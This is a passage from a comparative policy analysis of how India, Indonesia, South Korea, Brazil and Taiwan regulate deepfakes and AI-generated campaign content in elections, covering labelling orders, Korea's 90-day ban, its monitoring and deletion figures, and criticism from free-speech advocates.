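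Deleting a post also does little about copies. Joy's *Lok Sabha Election 2024* quotes the commission itself calling the spread of such material "dangerously unrestrained" because users can forward and re-share it. Yet parties only had to take down the post. The Indian Express noted that the commission had not mentioned WhatsApp, which has more than 500 million users in India. The problem had already arisen in Indonesia in October 2023, when a YouTube video used AI to make President Joko Widodo, known as Jokowi, appear to deliver a 2015 English speech in Mandarin. The video came down at once, but copies spread through messaging services among people eager to portray him as a friend of China.

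A party that broke the rule had to warn the staff member responsible, and the press note mentions no other consequence under the rule itself. The Indian Express described this as "lacking teeth". In one of the criminal cases, by contrast, Gupta faced up to seven years in prison over a post with 3,000 views. The press note also has no provision for parties to report what they removed, so outsiders could not measure compliance.

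The commission kept the rule after the election. *Social Media fake news and hate speech* (2024), a set of training slides from the Chief Electoral Officer, Delhi, dated that August, repeats it. According to the slides, material that parties and candidates post on their own accounts does not count as political advertising, so the commission's system of approving advertisements in advance does not apply to the posts that worried Lawyers Voice.

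### From prohibition to labels

The Pioneer's *EC issues advisory on use of AI in poll campaigning* (2025) reported that on 16 January 2025 the commission asked parties to label any material that AI had generated or significantly altered as "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" or "Synthetic Content". Labelling suited translated speeches and cartoon portraits much better than the 2024 letter, which made no provision for parties that wanted to use AI honestly.

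The commission issued a more detailed order on 24 October 2025, as the state of Bihar prepared to elect its assembly. It invoked Article 324 of the constitution, the source of its general power over elections, and applied the order to all general elections and by-elections until further notice, according to Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns* (2025). The order binds recognised parties, candidates and campaign representatives. A label must cover at least 10% of the visible area of an image or the first 10% of an audio clip. In a video, it must appear at the top of the screen. The metadata or caption must name whoever generated the content. Parties must also keep records of all their AI-generated material, including creator details and timestamps, for the commission to inspect. The three-hour removal duty still applies to misleading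 content on a party's official accounts.

The order also prohibits content that misrepresents someone's identity, appearance or voice without consent and in a way that can mislead voters. A candidate who clones his own voice for telephone calls has consented, so he needs only a label. A crude caricature of an opponent would probably be allowed too, since it misleads nobody. The rule is harder to apply to dead leaders such as Karunanidhi, who cannot consent, and neither Storyboard18 nor Business Today mentions any provision for someone to consent on his behalf.

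The labels are easy to lose. A 20-second audio clip needs a two-second notice at the start, which anyone can trim off. The wording quoted in The Morung Express' *ECI asks Bihar parties to disclose if campaign content is AI-generated* lets a party name the maker in "the metadata or accompanying caption", but a caption is lost when somebody downloads the video and shares it. The label on a video or image lasts longer because it is part of the picture. The records could help the commission settle who made a disputed clip, but a party that knowingly breaks the ban has good reason to leave the clip out of them.

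A petition before the Supreme Court of India (2025) in May of that year asked the judges to make the commission set up a "Deepfake Monitoring Cell" within 30 days. The government was also drafting duties for platforms. According to Vajiram & Ravi's *AI Content Labelling Latest News*, a summary for people studying for civil service exams, the commission's October label standards closely matched draft rules that the information technology ministry had recently proposed. Platform rules could cover synthetic media from people with no connection to a party, whom the commission's order does not cover.

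It is hard to establish how the commission has enforced its rules. Storyboard18 and Business Today both describe the earlier advisories in their reports on the October order, and neither mentions a party penalised under them. Reporters may have left such a case out. But even full compliance would leave little public evidence, because the rule relies on internal records and private warnings, with no published tally.

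The state elections of 2026 have not made this much clearer. That July, the commission trained more than 260 media officers, some of them from states that had just voted. *CEC Gyanesh Kumar Urges ECI to Prevent Misinformation* (2026) describes sessions on press notes, social media and answering false claims, but has no figures on labels, removals or penalties. The chief election commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar, cited record turnout in the state elections as proof that voters trust the system. Turnout is weak evidence of trust, because people also vote when a contest is close or when they are angry, and the percentage rises whenever officials strike absent voters off the roll. Nanjappa (2026) reported in *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur* that by October 2026 intelligence agencies expected deepfakes to be a far larger problem in the seven states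 that vote in 2027.

### Flattery and revival in Indonesia

Indonesia voted for a president and for national and regional legislatures on 14 February 2024. The electorate was unusually young, with millennials and Generation Z making up more than half of the 204.8 million registered voters. Three candidates ran for president: Prabowo Subianto, former Jakarta governor Anies Baswedan, and former Central Java governor Ganjar Pranowo.

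Prabowo's cartoon avatar was the most visible use of AI in the campaign. It softened the 72-year-old's stern reputation by making him chubby and "gemoy", a word for something adorable, and it appeared on billboards, shirts and stickers. Hadi and Gandryani (2025), in *Urgensi Pengaturan Penggunaan Artificial Intelligence dalam Undang-Undang Pemilu*, report that it was made with tools including the image generators Midjourney, Leonardo AI and Microsoft Bing and the video tool Pika Labs. They credit the cartoon with contributing to his victory, but offer no comparison that would separate its effect from those of his other advantages. The social media analyst Ismail Fahmi told Rayda (2024), in *Indonesia Elections 2024*, that people liked the cartoon at first, but that its appeal plummeted after they watched Prabowo lose his temper in the debates.

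The Prabowo and Ganjar campaigns also offered voters AI tools. Each had a chatbot that answered as the candidate might, and Prabowo's team had a tool that placed users in a selfie with him and his running mate, Jokowi's son Gibran Rakabuming Raka. When Ismail asked one of the chatbots for the seventh principle of Pancasila, the state philosophy, it gave a sixth and a seventh, although there are only five. Nobody had intended to deceive him, but such an error could give a voter a false idea of what a candidate believed. Anies's team declined to use AI in this way.

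The Suharto video was an open party advertisement. Erwin Aksa, deputy chairman of the Golkar party, posted it on Instagram and X in early January. Chen reported for CNN that Aksa said it reminded people how important their votes were. But BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign* quotes the simulated Suharto also inviting viewers to elect Golkar's candidates. Golkar had been Suharto's political vehicle during his 32 years in power, and it was now supporting Prabowo, Suharto's former son-in-law. Some viewers were angry that a party had put words into a dead man's mouth, and one told Aksa that he had "crossed the line".

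Other fakes had no declared author. In November 2023 videos showed both Prabowo and Anies speaking fluent Arabic, a language neither of them speaks, which appealed to devout Muslim voters. In a fake audio recording from January 2024, Surya Paloh, leader of one of the parties behind Anies, scolded him over his poor poll numbers, and Anies replied that he had tried his best. On 23 January Anies warned a rally that AI could now generate convincing audio and video. All three campaigns denied using AI to spread disinformation.

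*Deepfakes and Selective Belief* (Muhtadi and Wihardja, 2024) provides a rare measure of how far two of these fakes spread. It draws on face-to-face interviews with 2,020 voters between 2 and 9 February, 1,919 of whom had also answered questions the previous November. Interviewers showed everyone the scolding of Anies and the Arabic speech by Prabowo, then asked whether they had come across each one before and whether they believed the event had really happened.

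| | Had seen or heard it before | Believed it was real |
|---|---|---|
| Surya Paloh scolds Anies | 23.2% | 17.6% |
| Prabowo speaks Arabic | 18.6% | 28.2% |

The survey's report describes this exposure as low, but 23.2% of registered voters would be around 47 million people, a large audience for an anonymous fake. Some respondents may have been remembering news coverage of the clip or something similar. Voters who had favoured Anies in November were less likely to believe that he had received the scolding.

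The difference in the last column matters more for regulation. People believed the flattering fake considerably more often than the damaging one. Viewers may be less suspicious of flattering fakes, but Indonesian election law was designed to stop attacks.

### What the KPU and Bawaslu could do

In Indonesia, the General Elections Commission (KPU) runs elections and writes the detailed rules, while the supervisory agency, Bawaslu, watches for violations. In June 2023, eight months before the vote, the KPU announced that AI was beyond its remit and that campaigns could use it as long as they broke no existing law (Suhenda, 2023, *KPU won’t regulate AI campaigning, leaving voters to tell between facts, lies*). RSIS's *AI and Elections* (2024) called this hands-off stance surprising. The KPU had rules against hate speech, defamation and false information in online campaigning, but none on AI.

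The 2017 election law had two gaps. It barred candidates from attacking opponents, but officials could apply it only if they proved that the people who made and spread a fake had direct links to a campaign team. This requirement protected whoever was behind the Anies audio. The law also did not prohibit flattery. Titi Anggraeni, an election law expert at the University of Indonesia, told Rayda that the law covered defamation, provoking unrest and threats of violence, so the Suharto and Arabic videos fell outside it even though they were disinformation. Prosecutors could still use the penal code or the law on electronic information against slander or hoaxes, but those cases went through the police and the courts, which work too slowly for the last weeks of a campaign.

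Bawaslu's main tool was monitoring. Its chairman, Rahmat Bagja, said his staff reviewed election videos, decided which were hoaxes, and worked with the communications ministry and the platforms to have false content removed. In January 2023, Bawaslu had also set up a digital community where the public could report disinformation, according to a government list published by Bappenas, the planning ministry. For the campaigns' own AI content, it had only a voluntary agreement. All 18 national parties, the three presidential tickets and Bawaslu signed a framework on the use of social media in campaigning, according to Thai PBS World's *Indonesia CSOs fight “deep fake” elections*.

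In December 2023, the communications ministry issued an advisory circular on AI ethics to companies working with the technology. In GovInsider's *Indonesian government encourages ethical AI to tackle deepfakes*, ministry official Usman Kansong suggested checking whether the words suit the person's character. In the fakes he had seen, the voice was similar but the words were out of character. This test is reasonable for the Anies audio, which experts doubted because of its unnatural phrasing, but it fails for the Suharto fake because he might well have asked people to vote for Golkar.

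Perludem, a non-profit association that campaigns for fair elections, suggested in time for the vote that the KPU and Bawaslu jointly require a disclaimer on all campaign content made with AI. Hadi and Gandryani blame the inaction on a legal vacuum, because the election law does not mention AI. But India's commission had no law on AI either, and it used its authority under old statutes to write a rule within four days of a court hearing. The KPU already regulated online campaigning, so a disclaimer would have been a small addition to its rules. A lack of will seems to explain the inaction at least as well as the legal vacuum does, although the KPU may have feared a legal challenge in the middle of the campaign.

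### The ruling on candidates' pictures

The clearest Indonesian rule came from judges, almost eleven months after the election. Gugum Ridho Putra, an advocate who had also criticised the Suharto video, challenged the 2017 law's definition of campaigning, which includes persuading voters by presenting a candidate's "self-image". He argued that the phrase allowed candidates to remake themselves with AI. His evidence, set out in the full decision published by the Constitutional Court of Indonesia, included American experiments from 1987 in which changing a candidate's photograph changed how people voted. The experiments used ordinary photographs, so they show that appearance matters but provide little evidence about AI in particular.

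Putra asked the court to require candidates to use recent pictures and voice recordings without any digital or AI manipulation, or at least to state legibly that they had altered them. The court granted only part of this request on 2 January 2025. VOI's *The Constitutional Court Affirms That Election Campaign Photos Should Not Be Overdesigned* reports that the judges required photographs or pictures of candidates to be original and recent, without excessive manipulation by AI. They based this on the constitutional principle that elections must be honest, and reasoned that a false image damages voters' ability to choose rationally.

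The ruling would have changed little in 2024. The fake Anies audio was a voice recording that no candidate had presented as his own self-image, and Suharto was not a candidate. The ruling might have applied only to Prabowo's cartoon, which was not an original photograph but was so obviously a drawing that it hardly misled anyone about his appearance. A smoothed portrait on a poster might deceive more people, but the word "excessively" leaves officials to decide how much smoothing is too much. The court did not adopt the labelling alternative, which would have been easier to apply than a judgement about degree. In November 2025, Hadi and Gandryani noted in the parliament's law journal that Indonesia still had no specific rules on AI in elections. They urged legislators to pass a general AI law and revise the election law so that the KPU and Bawaslu could write those rules.

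| | India, May 2024 | India, October 2025 | Indonesia, 2017 law | Indonesia, January 2025 ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Parties | Parties, candidates, campaign representatives | Campaigns | Candidates and parties |
| Deepfake attacking a rival | Banned | Banned if misleading | Banned if officials can link it to a campaign team | Not covered |
| Flattering deepfake of one's own candidate | Banned, read literally | Allowed with a label | No rule | Excessively altered pictures banned; voices not covered |
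| Label on synthetic media | None | Required | None | None |

India's October order is the most practical of the four because a campaign can follow it without guessing what an official will think. It allows a translated speech if it is labeled, but prohibits a fabricated confession attributed to a rival. Whether labels help voters has to be tested by experiment.

### Anonymous and proxy accounts

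Critics object that rules for parties miss the people most likely to deceive. A party can label everything on its official account and leave fabricated attacks to an unofficial supporters' page. Cases in both countries partly support this objection. The makers of the Anies audio and the Arabic speeches remained undeclared, and the Indian fakes of film stars circulated through ordinary users' accounts, with Congress imagery that anyone could have added.

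Since 2024, India's election commission has told parties to report fake accounts to the platforms and to escalate cases that the platforms leave unresolved. It repeated this in October 2025, as *ECI's AI Warning* reported. Parties have an interest in the outcome, so a party will not report a proxy that helps it, but its rivals will. Between them, parties could catch most fakes that attack somebody, but they are much less likely to catch flattering ones, which have no obvious victim. Reports also depend on the platforms' willingness to act, and parties can escalate a complaint only after the platform has failed to resolve it.

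The other reply is that the police can find anonymous users. They identified Gupta by his internet address within a day or so of his post. But his post had 11 likes, and in the larger group of arrests, police detained workers for the main opposition party while voting was under way. Criminal law can be used against proxies, but using it during a campaign risks partisan enforcement, which a party-based rule with modest penalties largely avoids.

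There is also a good argument for regulating parties first, even if others escape the rules. Most fakes fail because they lack an audience, which parties already have. The Suharto video got millions of views from the account of a named politician, whom the KPU could have held responsible without having to trace the source. A rule for official accounts therefore covers some of the most widely seen synthetic media in an election and takes very little effort to enforce.

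The argument weakens as rules for official accounts become stricter, since a campaign then gains more by moving its fakes to unofficial accounts. Indonesia makes this easy because its rules require a proven link to a campaign team. South Korea avoided the problem by banning campaign deepfakes no matter who makes them, but its officials then had to search the internet for violations. Holding a party responsible for accounts that its staff or paid contractors run would take less work. India's record-keeping rule could support this if the commission extended it to contractors and checked the records during the campaign, when finding a false entry would still be useful.

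## Bans enforced by monitoring and deletion: South Korea, Brazil and Taiwan

South Korean officials searching online for campaign deepfakes found more than 10,000 posts that broke the country's ban in the 2025 presidential election. Brazil's electoral court also bans deepfakes and can strip politicians who use them of their candidacy or office. In Taiwan, a candidate who appears in a fake can start the process by requesting a forensic check, after which the platform must act.

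### Why South Korea chose a ban

During South Korea's 2022 presidential campaign, the main candidates, Yoon Suk Yeol and Lee Jae-myung, both used AI avatars of themselves to announce their pledges. Yoon's avatar gave cheeky answers to questions from the public and was popular with voters in their twenties and thirties. The National Election Commission, which runs the country's elections, did not object. According to the legal newspaper 한국법률일보, the commission's standard at the time allowed labelled campaign deepfakes that were neither false nor defamatory.

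In the local elections a few months later, a clip spread in which Yoon, by then president, seemed to endorse the conservative candidate for head of Namhae County. The Korea Times' *April 10 elections under threat from AI deepfake manipulation* (2024) reports that it led viewers to believe he had abandoned his political neutrality. The commission could do little because the election law had no penalty for such videos, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026).

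When a committee of South Korea's National Assembly took up AI campaign content in November 2023, its members at first leaned towards allowing it with a label, and they discussed how much money it could save campaigns. Jang Dong-hyeok of the conservative People Power Party then argued that it would be hard to define in law which videos counted as fake, and that there was a lot of room for abuse. His argument helped persuade the committee to ban all realistic AI campaign material for 90 days before a vote. A blanket ban still needs a definition of what it covers, but officials do not have to decide whether a video is false or whether its maker meant to deceive.

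Legislators looked at California's 60-day restriction but took their 90-day period from an existing Korean rule that stops members of parliament from publishing reports on their own work before an election. The subcommittee's chairman, Kim Young-bae, told Asia Business Daily that he had expected more controversy (*'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of Political Reform Special Committee*). The Assembly passed the amendment on 20 December 2023, and it took effect on 29 January 2024, 18 days into the 90-day period before the general election of 10 April.

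### What Article 82-8 forbids

The amendment added Article 82-8 to the Public Official Election Act. From 90 days before an election until polling day, nobody may make, edit, distribute, screen or post deepfakes for campaigning. The article defines these as virtual sounds, images or videos, made with AI or similar technology, that are hard to distinguish from reality. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won, according to Kim's *6·3 제21대 대통령선거에서 지지하는 예비후보자의 딥보이스 음성 또는 딥페이크 이미지를 제작해*. The Korea Times gave only the maximum fine, about $37,400 at the time. The minimum fine, roughly $7,500, applies even to someone who shared a single picture.

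Before the 90 days begin, campaigners may use deepfakes if they label them as the commission prescribes. Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'* reported when the law passed that leaving out the label can bring a fine of up to 10 million won. An unlabelled deepfake that also spreads falsehoods about a candidate carries a heavier penalty than the same falsehood in another form.

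The National Election Commission's casebook for the June 2026 local elections, *정치관계법 사례예시집* (2026), explains how the commission interprets the article. Campaigners must delete even labelled deepfakes from the internet before the 90 days begin, including a candidate's own AI avatar. Labelling a deepfake does not exempt it from the ban during that period, as the interior minister, Yoon Ho-jung, repeated in Asia Business Daily's *Prime Minister Kim* (2026).

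When officials decide whether a video is "hard to distinguish from reality", they disregard what a viewer might notice by studying it closely or already know about the subject. The commission's representative went further at a meeting with Korean web companies in April 2025, saying that a video breaks the law "if there is even a slight possibility of misunderstanding", according to Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*. Even a cartoon can fall under the ban if it uses a candidate's real voice and the whole scene could pass for something that happened.

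The casebook excludes text from the ban, even if AI wrote it, and counts a screenshot of such text as text. It also excludes edits made by hand in programs such as Photoshop or Paint, but the ban may cover versions of those programs with AI functions. An editor who cut the word "not" from a speech, as someone did with one of Rahul Gandhi's in India, would therefore not break Article 82-8, although the older offence of publishing falsehoods about a candidate might still apply.

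Politicians may use deepfakes during the window to report on their work in parliament, and parties may use them for ordinary party business and certain publicity for primaries. Anybody may use them to encourage people to vote, as long as the deepfakes don't favour a party or candidate. Because these exceptions depend on who is speaking, a lawmaker's AI video about her own record can be a lawful report, while the commission treats a supporter's deepfake about the same record as campaigning.

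### From a monitor's screen to a deletion request

The commission set up a special team on 9 April 2025, ahead of the presidential election on 3 June. Including the monitoring groups in the 17 provinces and large cities, about 500 people were looking for deepfakes, according to Asia Business Daily's *Eradicating Deepfake in Presidential Election... National Election Commission Deploys Large-scale Surveillance Personnel*. They concentrated on large online communities. For the 2026 local elections, the commission had a 440-member team working from December 2025. That team also dealt with other forms of false information and defamation.

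Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's election watchdog introduces AI solution to detect deepfake videos* (2025) describes how the team checks a post. A monitor watches and listens to it first. If the monitor cannot easily tell whether it is real, the team runs it through detection software, mainly Aegis, which the National Forensic Service developed with a research institute. The team then compares the result with those of other programs. AI experts judge the cases that remain.

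Older detectors looked for the distortions that early image generators left behind. Aegis can also recognise the output of diffusion models, newer generators that start from random noise and gradually remove it to produce a clean picture. The interior ministry reported about 92% accuracy for a model it had built with the same forensic service (Ahn, 2026, *Over 10,000 ‘AI·deepfake illegal election materials’ proliferated during the presidential election*). This figure does not show how often the model mistakes a genuine video for a fake. If it were wrong about 8% of genuine videos, a search through 10,000 of them would wrongly flag 800, so the human checks matter a great deal.

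The software is also limited to estimating whether AI made a video. Officials have to decide the other legal questions, which are whether the video could pass for real and whether it was meant to win or lose votes for somebody. Korean law doesn't count a simple expression of opinion about an election as campaigning, so it can be hard to tell whether a picture that a fan posts without comment counts. In May 2026 an AI-generated picture showed the back of a man who looked like Cho Kuk, a candidate in a parliamentary by-election, carrying shopping bags through a market in his party's jacket. Thousands of people saw it before it came out that AI had made it, and Cho's campaign denied making it. In Indonesia no rule would have covered such a flattering image, but in South Korea it is illegal if its maker meant it as campaigning.

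When the commission concludes that a post is illegal, it asks the platform to delete it. The commission cannot remove posts, but its requests have a firm basis in law. It can also warn the person responsible for the post, refer the case for investigation or file a criminal complaint, but nearly all cases end with the deletion request. By the eve of the 2024 general election, the commission had made 384 such requests, issued one warning and sent two requests for compliance, according to Asia Business Daily's *Illegal Election Campaigns Rampant Online... Election Commission Requests Deletion of 73,000 Cases*. It had filed no criminal complaint over a deepfake.

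South Korea's election commission filed its first complaint over deepfake electioneering on 29 May 2025, five days before the presidential election, against three people who ran YouTube channels. Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering* reports that the accusations included 35 posts of images showing candidates in prison clothes in a cell, and ten videos in which AI-generated newsreaders presented items meant to help or harm a candidate.

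Other reports also describe a "first" case. In December 2025 MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) reported that two people in North Gyeongsang Province had been fined 5 million won each. That is half the maximum for a missing label and below the minimum fine under the 90-day ban, so the two had probably broken the labelling rule. Korea JoongAng Daily describes a February 2026 complaint as the first. It was against Park Seong-jin, who wanted to become mayor of a district in Ulsan and had posted an AI-generated news report in which Time magazine named him as the person to lead the district. The 90-day window for that election opened only on 5 March, so the complaint concerned false information, not the ban. Park withdrew from the race two weeks later.

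### More fakes or more searching

The commission counted 129 illegal deepfake posts from 29 January to 16 February 2024, and 387 by 9 April, the eve of the vote. The interior ministry's figure for the same election is 388, so the commission may have found one more post on polling day or soon after. The higher figure also fits a total the commission later gave to a member of parliament. That total was 10,898 deepfake posts over four elections, which equals 388 plus the 10,510 from the 2025 presidential election.

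| Election | Counted up to | Deepfake posts |
|---|---|---|
| General election, April 2024 | 16 February 2024 | 129 |
| | 9 April 2024 | 387 |
| | Whole election | 388 |
| Presidential election, June 2025 | Whole election | 10,510 |
| Local elections, June 2026 | 20 May 2026 | 8,832 |
| | 27 May 2026 | 10,319 |

The last figure comes from Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations* and covers deletion requests up to a week before the vote. The commission had made nearly 1,500 requests in the previous seven days. At that rate, it would have passed the 2025 total a day later.

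In 2024 the monitors found almost seven fakes a day until the middle of February and fewer than five a day after that. These figures show no sign of the surge people had feared in the last weeks before polling day, although the early figure may include older posts that the new ban had just made illegal.

The count for 2025 was 27 times higher, but that doesn't mean Koreans made 27 times as many fakes. The commission had created a dedicated team and was using software it had not had a year earlier. The interior ministry said a forensic model it shared with the commission helped find more than 10,000 illegal items, according to Financial News' *AI to Block Deepfakes... Completion of Detection Model Development* (2025). The count is also of posts, so every copy of a picture adds to it, and the three YouTubers alone account for at least 45. The strict test of "even a slight possibility of misunderstanding"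 also raises the count.

Some of the increase was surely real. Such images had become much easier to make, and in April 2025 the commission cited the craze for turning profile pictures into Studio Ghibli cartoons as a sign that anyone could now make them. A presidential race also gives people a few well-known politicians to mock. Clips that spread that spring showed Lee in a police cell and the conservative politician Han Dong-hoon taking off a wig.

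The 2025 and 2026 counts are more comparable, because the monitoring teams were of similar size and both had detection software. The totals were close, even though image and video generators had improved for another year. Either the supply of fakes had levelled off or the teams had reached the number of posts they could process. The elections also differed, since local elections involve many more candidates, most of them little known. To separate the two explanations, the commission would have to run the same search at every election, with the same software and search terms, and publish the result beside the total.

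Counts of serious cases are far smaller. In the presidential election, investigators asked the National Forensic Service to analyse 13 deepfake cases that involved candidates. By 20 May 2026, the commission had made 8,832 deletion requests. It had also issued 32 warnings, filed two complaints and asked for one investigation in cases it considered deliberate or malicious, about one such action for every 250 requests. By polling day, the police had caught 4,191 suspected election offenders, including 51 people in 32 deepfake cases, according to Asia Business Daily's *From Deepfakes to Assault*. Half of the 32 cases involved video, 15 involved still images and only one involved a voice, the medium that caused trouble in Slovakia. Voice clones may be rarer in South Korea, or they may circulate where monitors cannot find them, since the commission admits that it has trouble finding material in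 closed group chats on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service.

### Posts that outlast the election

Some posts stay online after a deletion request. Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Jung Heeyong* reported data that the commission had given to Jung, a People Power Party member of parliament. Across the four elections from 2022 to 2025, the commission had found 251,379 posts that broke election law, of which 11,105 (4.4%) were still online. These figures cover all violations, most of which concerned the illegal publication of opinion polls. Deepfakes made up about one post in 23, and there is no separate figure for how many of them were still online.

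| Platform | Illegal posts found | Still online | Share reported as still online | Share implied by the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | 79,671 | 8,338 | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| X | 11,615 | 1,374 | 10.3% | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 2,503 | 202 | 7% | 8.1% |

The reported shares are all somewhat lower than the counts imply, perhaps because the commission calculated them from a different base. By either measure, about one in ten flagged posts on the big American platforms stayed up, some for years.

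The delay before deletion is a bigger problem for an election. Korean platforms took 3.5 days on average to delete posts, and foreign ones took 13.6. At that pace, a post flagged on Instagram in the last two weeks of a campaign will typically still be up when people vote, although a few posts that stay up for months may raise the average above the typical delay. The commission has closer relations with domestic companies. Naver and Kakao, which run the largest Korean portals, attended the April 2025 meeting, where their industry body promised to cooperate. The reported list of participants includes none of the big foreign social networks.

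For the 2026 election, the South Korean government tried to shorten the delay by convening a joint body of regulators and platform operators to delete and block false news until the vote. Platforms can still take two weeks to remove a campaign deepfake that they are showing to thousands of people, even though an individual who shares it risks prison.

### Brazil's electoral court

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court approved 12 resolutions before the municipal elections of October 2024. According to Soon and Quek, one of them, on campaign material, prohibits deepfakes and requires campaigns to disclose other AI-generated or AI-altered content. It also restricts chatbots and avatars that simulate a conversation between a candidate and a real person. In Indonesia, Prabowo's and Ganjar's teams both offered voters such chatbots.

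Whether labelled synthetic media is allowed depends mainly on the date in South Korea and on the content in Brazil. A Brazilian campaign may publish an AI-generated illustration a week before the vote if it discloses how the image was made, but it may not use AI to make a rival appear to say something they never said, even with a label. Brazil's approach benefits honest campaigns, which can keep using AI for translation or design until polling day. It also gives judges more work, because they have to decide in each case whether something is a deepfake or merely AI-made.

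The main sanction is that a candidate who uses a deepfake can be barred from standing, or removed from office if already elected. This threatens a serious candidate far more than a fine, which a campaign can treat as an expense. Like India's rules for parties, it works best against material that a campaign publishes under its own name. If the maker is anonymous, the court has to establish that the candidate was behind the fake before it removes anyone. Otherwise a rival could plant a deepfake that flatters the candidate and then complain about it. Removing a mayor after the vote also cancels the choice of the people who elected her, many of whom may never have seen the video.

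Anonymous fakes are therefore mostly left to the platforms, which the resolution also requires to remove prohibited content. Brazil's court can enforce this with the power it gave itself in 2022 to order rapid removals and suspend accounts, which makes it much stronger than the Korean commission.

The judges who wrote Brazil's ban also decide disputes about what it means, which is both a strength of the ban and the main objection to it. In South Korea, someone who runs a website can at least challenge the election commission's decision before judges who had no part in it. The Brazilian court could answer part of the criticism, including the United Nations rapporteur's complaint about confidential decisions, by publishing its removal orders with reasons. Users and researchers could then see what it counts as a deepfake.

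### Taiwan's request from the candidate

In Taiwan, a candidate who finds a deepfake of herself can ask the police to examine it. If they confirm it is fake, she sends the finding to the platform or broadcaster, which must remove the recording or restrict access to it. This procedure doesn't require anyone to search the internet for deepfakes, and it gives the platform a forensic opinion instead of just the candidate's complaint.

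In Taiwan, a candidate's denial that a recording is genuine only starts an examination. This protects voters as well as candidates, because politicians can dismiss genuine recordings as fake, and a rule requiring platforms to delete whatever a candidate denied would help dishonest candidates most. The process also leaves alone fakes that nobody objects to, such as a supporter's flattering portrait of a candidate, which take up much of the Korean monitors' time.

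This route is slow, and a campaign may not have time to wait for forensic work. AFP, working with outside specialists, needed six hours to analyse the Slovak clip, and a careful police opinion could easily take longer. A candidate would do well to deny the recording publicly at once, without waiting for the examination. The route is also of little use against fakes that don't show a candidate, such as a false announcement about polling hours, because there is no candidate to complain.

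Taiwan's criminal law can apply to some AI-generated election falsehoods. In the case study *AI生成或深度偽造（Deepfake）影音、圖片、文字妨害選舉公正性案例研究* (2023), Taiwan's Supreme Prosecutors Office considered which offences someone might commit by spreading AI-generated falsehoods. Its example was the fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon that circulated in May 2023, after which the S&P 500 share index briefly fell by 0.3%. For elections, the office cited provisions that carry up to five years in prison for spreading rumours or falsehoods to get a candidate elected or defeated, if the falsehood is enough to harm the public or another person.

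These provisions apply whatever the technology, so they cover miscaptioned photographs as well as voice clones. Prosecutors must prove falsity, intent and potential harm, whereas prosecutors applying South Korea's Article 82-8 need to show only that someone used realistic AI-generated material to campaign.

### Satire, truth and consent

On 1 October 2025, Open Net Korea, an internet freedom group, asked South Korea's Constitutional Court to strike down Article 82-8. *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025) argues that the article applies regardless of whether a deepfake is true or false, whether the person in it agreed and whether it carries a label. The article could therefore be used to punish people for reconstructing a real event that nobody filmed, parodying a candidate's bad behaviour, altering a video only to improve the weather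 at a rally, or campaigning behind an invented face because they fear reprisals.

Lasse Schuldt makes a related criticism in Verfassungsblog's *Every Fake You Make* (2024). He writes that earlier Asian laws on false news mostly required likely harm to a public interest, such as public order or a fair election, whereas the Korean ban presumes harm. He expects other governments to copy this approach because probable harm is difficult to prove and deepfakes are multiplying. He also worries that officials will end up deciding what counts as reality.

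The ban covers only realistic material used for campaigning, and only for 90 days, so defenders can reply to critics that it is narrow and that an obvious caricature should be safe. The commission's reading of "realistic" weakens that reply. When pictures showed candidates in prison clothes, anyone who followed the news knew that Lee was out campaigning and not in a cell, so many viewers would have taken his picture as an insult or a joke. The casebook tells officials to disregard that kind of background knowledge. Political satire depends on it, since the audience has to know the real person to see what the satirist has changed.

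The government defends the ban on grounds of speed and trust. In April 2026 the prime minister, Kim Min-seok, argued that fabricated scenes and statements attack public confidence in the electoral system as well as individual candidates. The commission adds that a candidate may never recover from a false accusation. Jeon Chang-bae, who heads a Korean association for AI ethics, described to The Korea Times the case that worries people most, a defamatory deepfake that gets millions of views the day before the vote, when there is no time to check it. Under a blanket ban, officials can request its removal without first checking whether what it shows is true.

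That saving is smaller than it looks. Officials can start checking whether a candidate said something by asking the candidate, which takes minutes, and the recording's origin often gives further clues. If a foreign platform then needs 13.6 days on average to act, a few hours of extra checking make little difference to how many people see the post. Faster deletion would help far more, and it would help just as much under a narrower rule.

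Singapore's government proposed such a rule in September 2024. Schuldt criticises this rule too, because it requires no proof of harm. It covers online election advertising that realistically shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not say or do, if some people would reasonably believe it. Private messages and authorised news organisations are exempt. A rule like this would still cover a defamatory deepfake of a candidate on the eve of the vote, but not an invented newsreader or a brightened sky. It would not have covered the fake Yoon endorsement of 2022, because Yoon was by then president and not a candidate, so South Korea would have to extend it to other politicians. South Korea also already had a remedy for the most harmful fakes. Open Net points out that, even before the ban, the commission itself regarded deepfakes with false content as punishable under the older offence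 of publishing falsehoods.

The narrower rule would not cover some flattering and trivial posts, which officials are already unpopular for pursuing. Supporters ask the commission why it interferes with posts they made simply as fans, and some politicians think policing such content post by post is unrealistic. The commission would also have to explain more of its decisions, because the use of AI would no longer be a sufficient reason.

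Court review can come too late to restore a wrongly deleted post before an election. On 11 December 2025 South Korea's Supreme Court found that an election commission had acted unlawfully when it asked for the deletion of posts on Womad, an online community for women. The posts criticised media bias against female candidates and condemned an attack on a female campaigner, and the commission had classed them as disparagement on grounds of gender. According to Open Net Korea's *Victory for Free Speech* (2026), the court reasoned that the commission can restrict such speech only if it relates directly to a candidate and clearly aims to influence the result. The case did not involve AI, but the commission had used the same kind of deletion request that is used against synthetic media. The judgment, *2023두39601 정보 삭제 요청 처분 취소* (2025), dates the request to 13 April 2020, more than five and a half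 years before the ruling, which sent the case back to a lower court.

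## Tracing and punishing the maker: the New Hampshire robocall and American law

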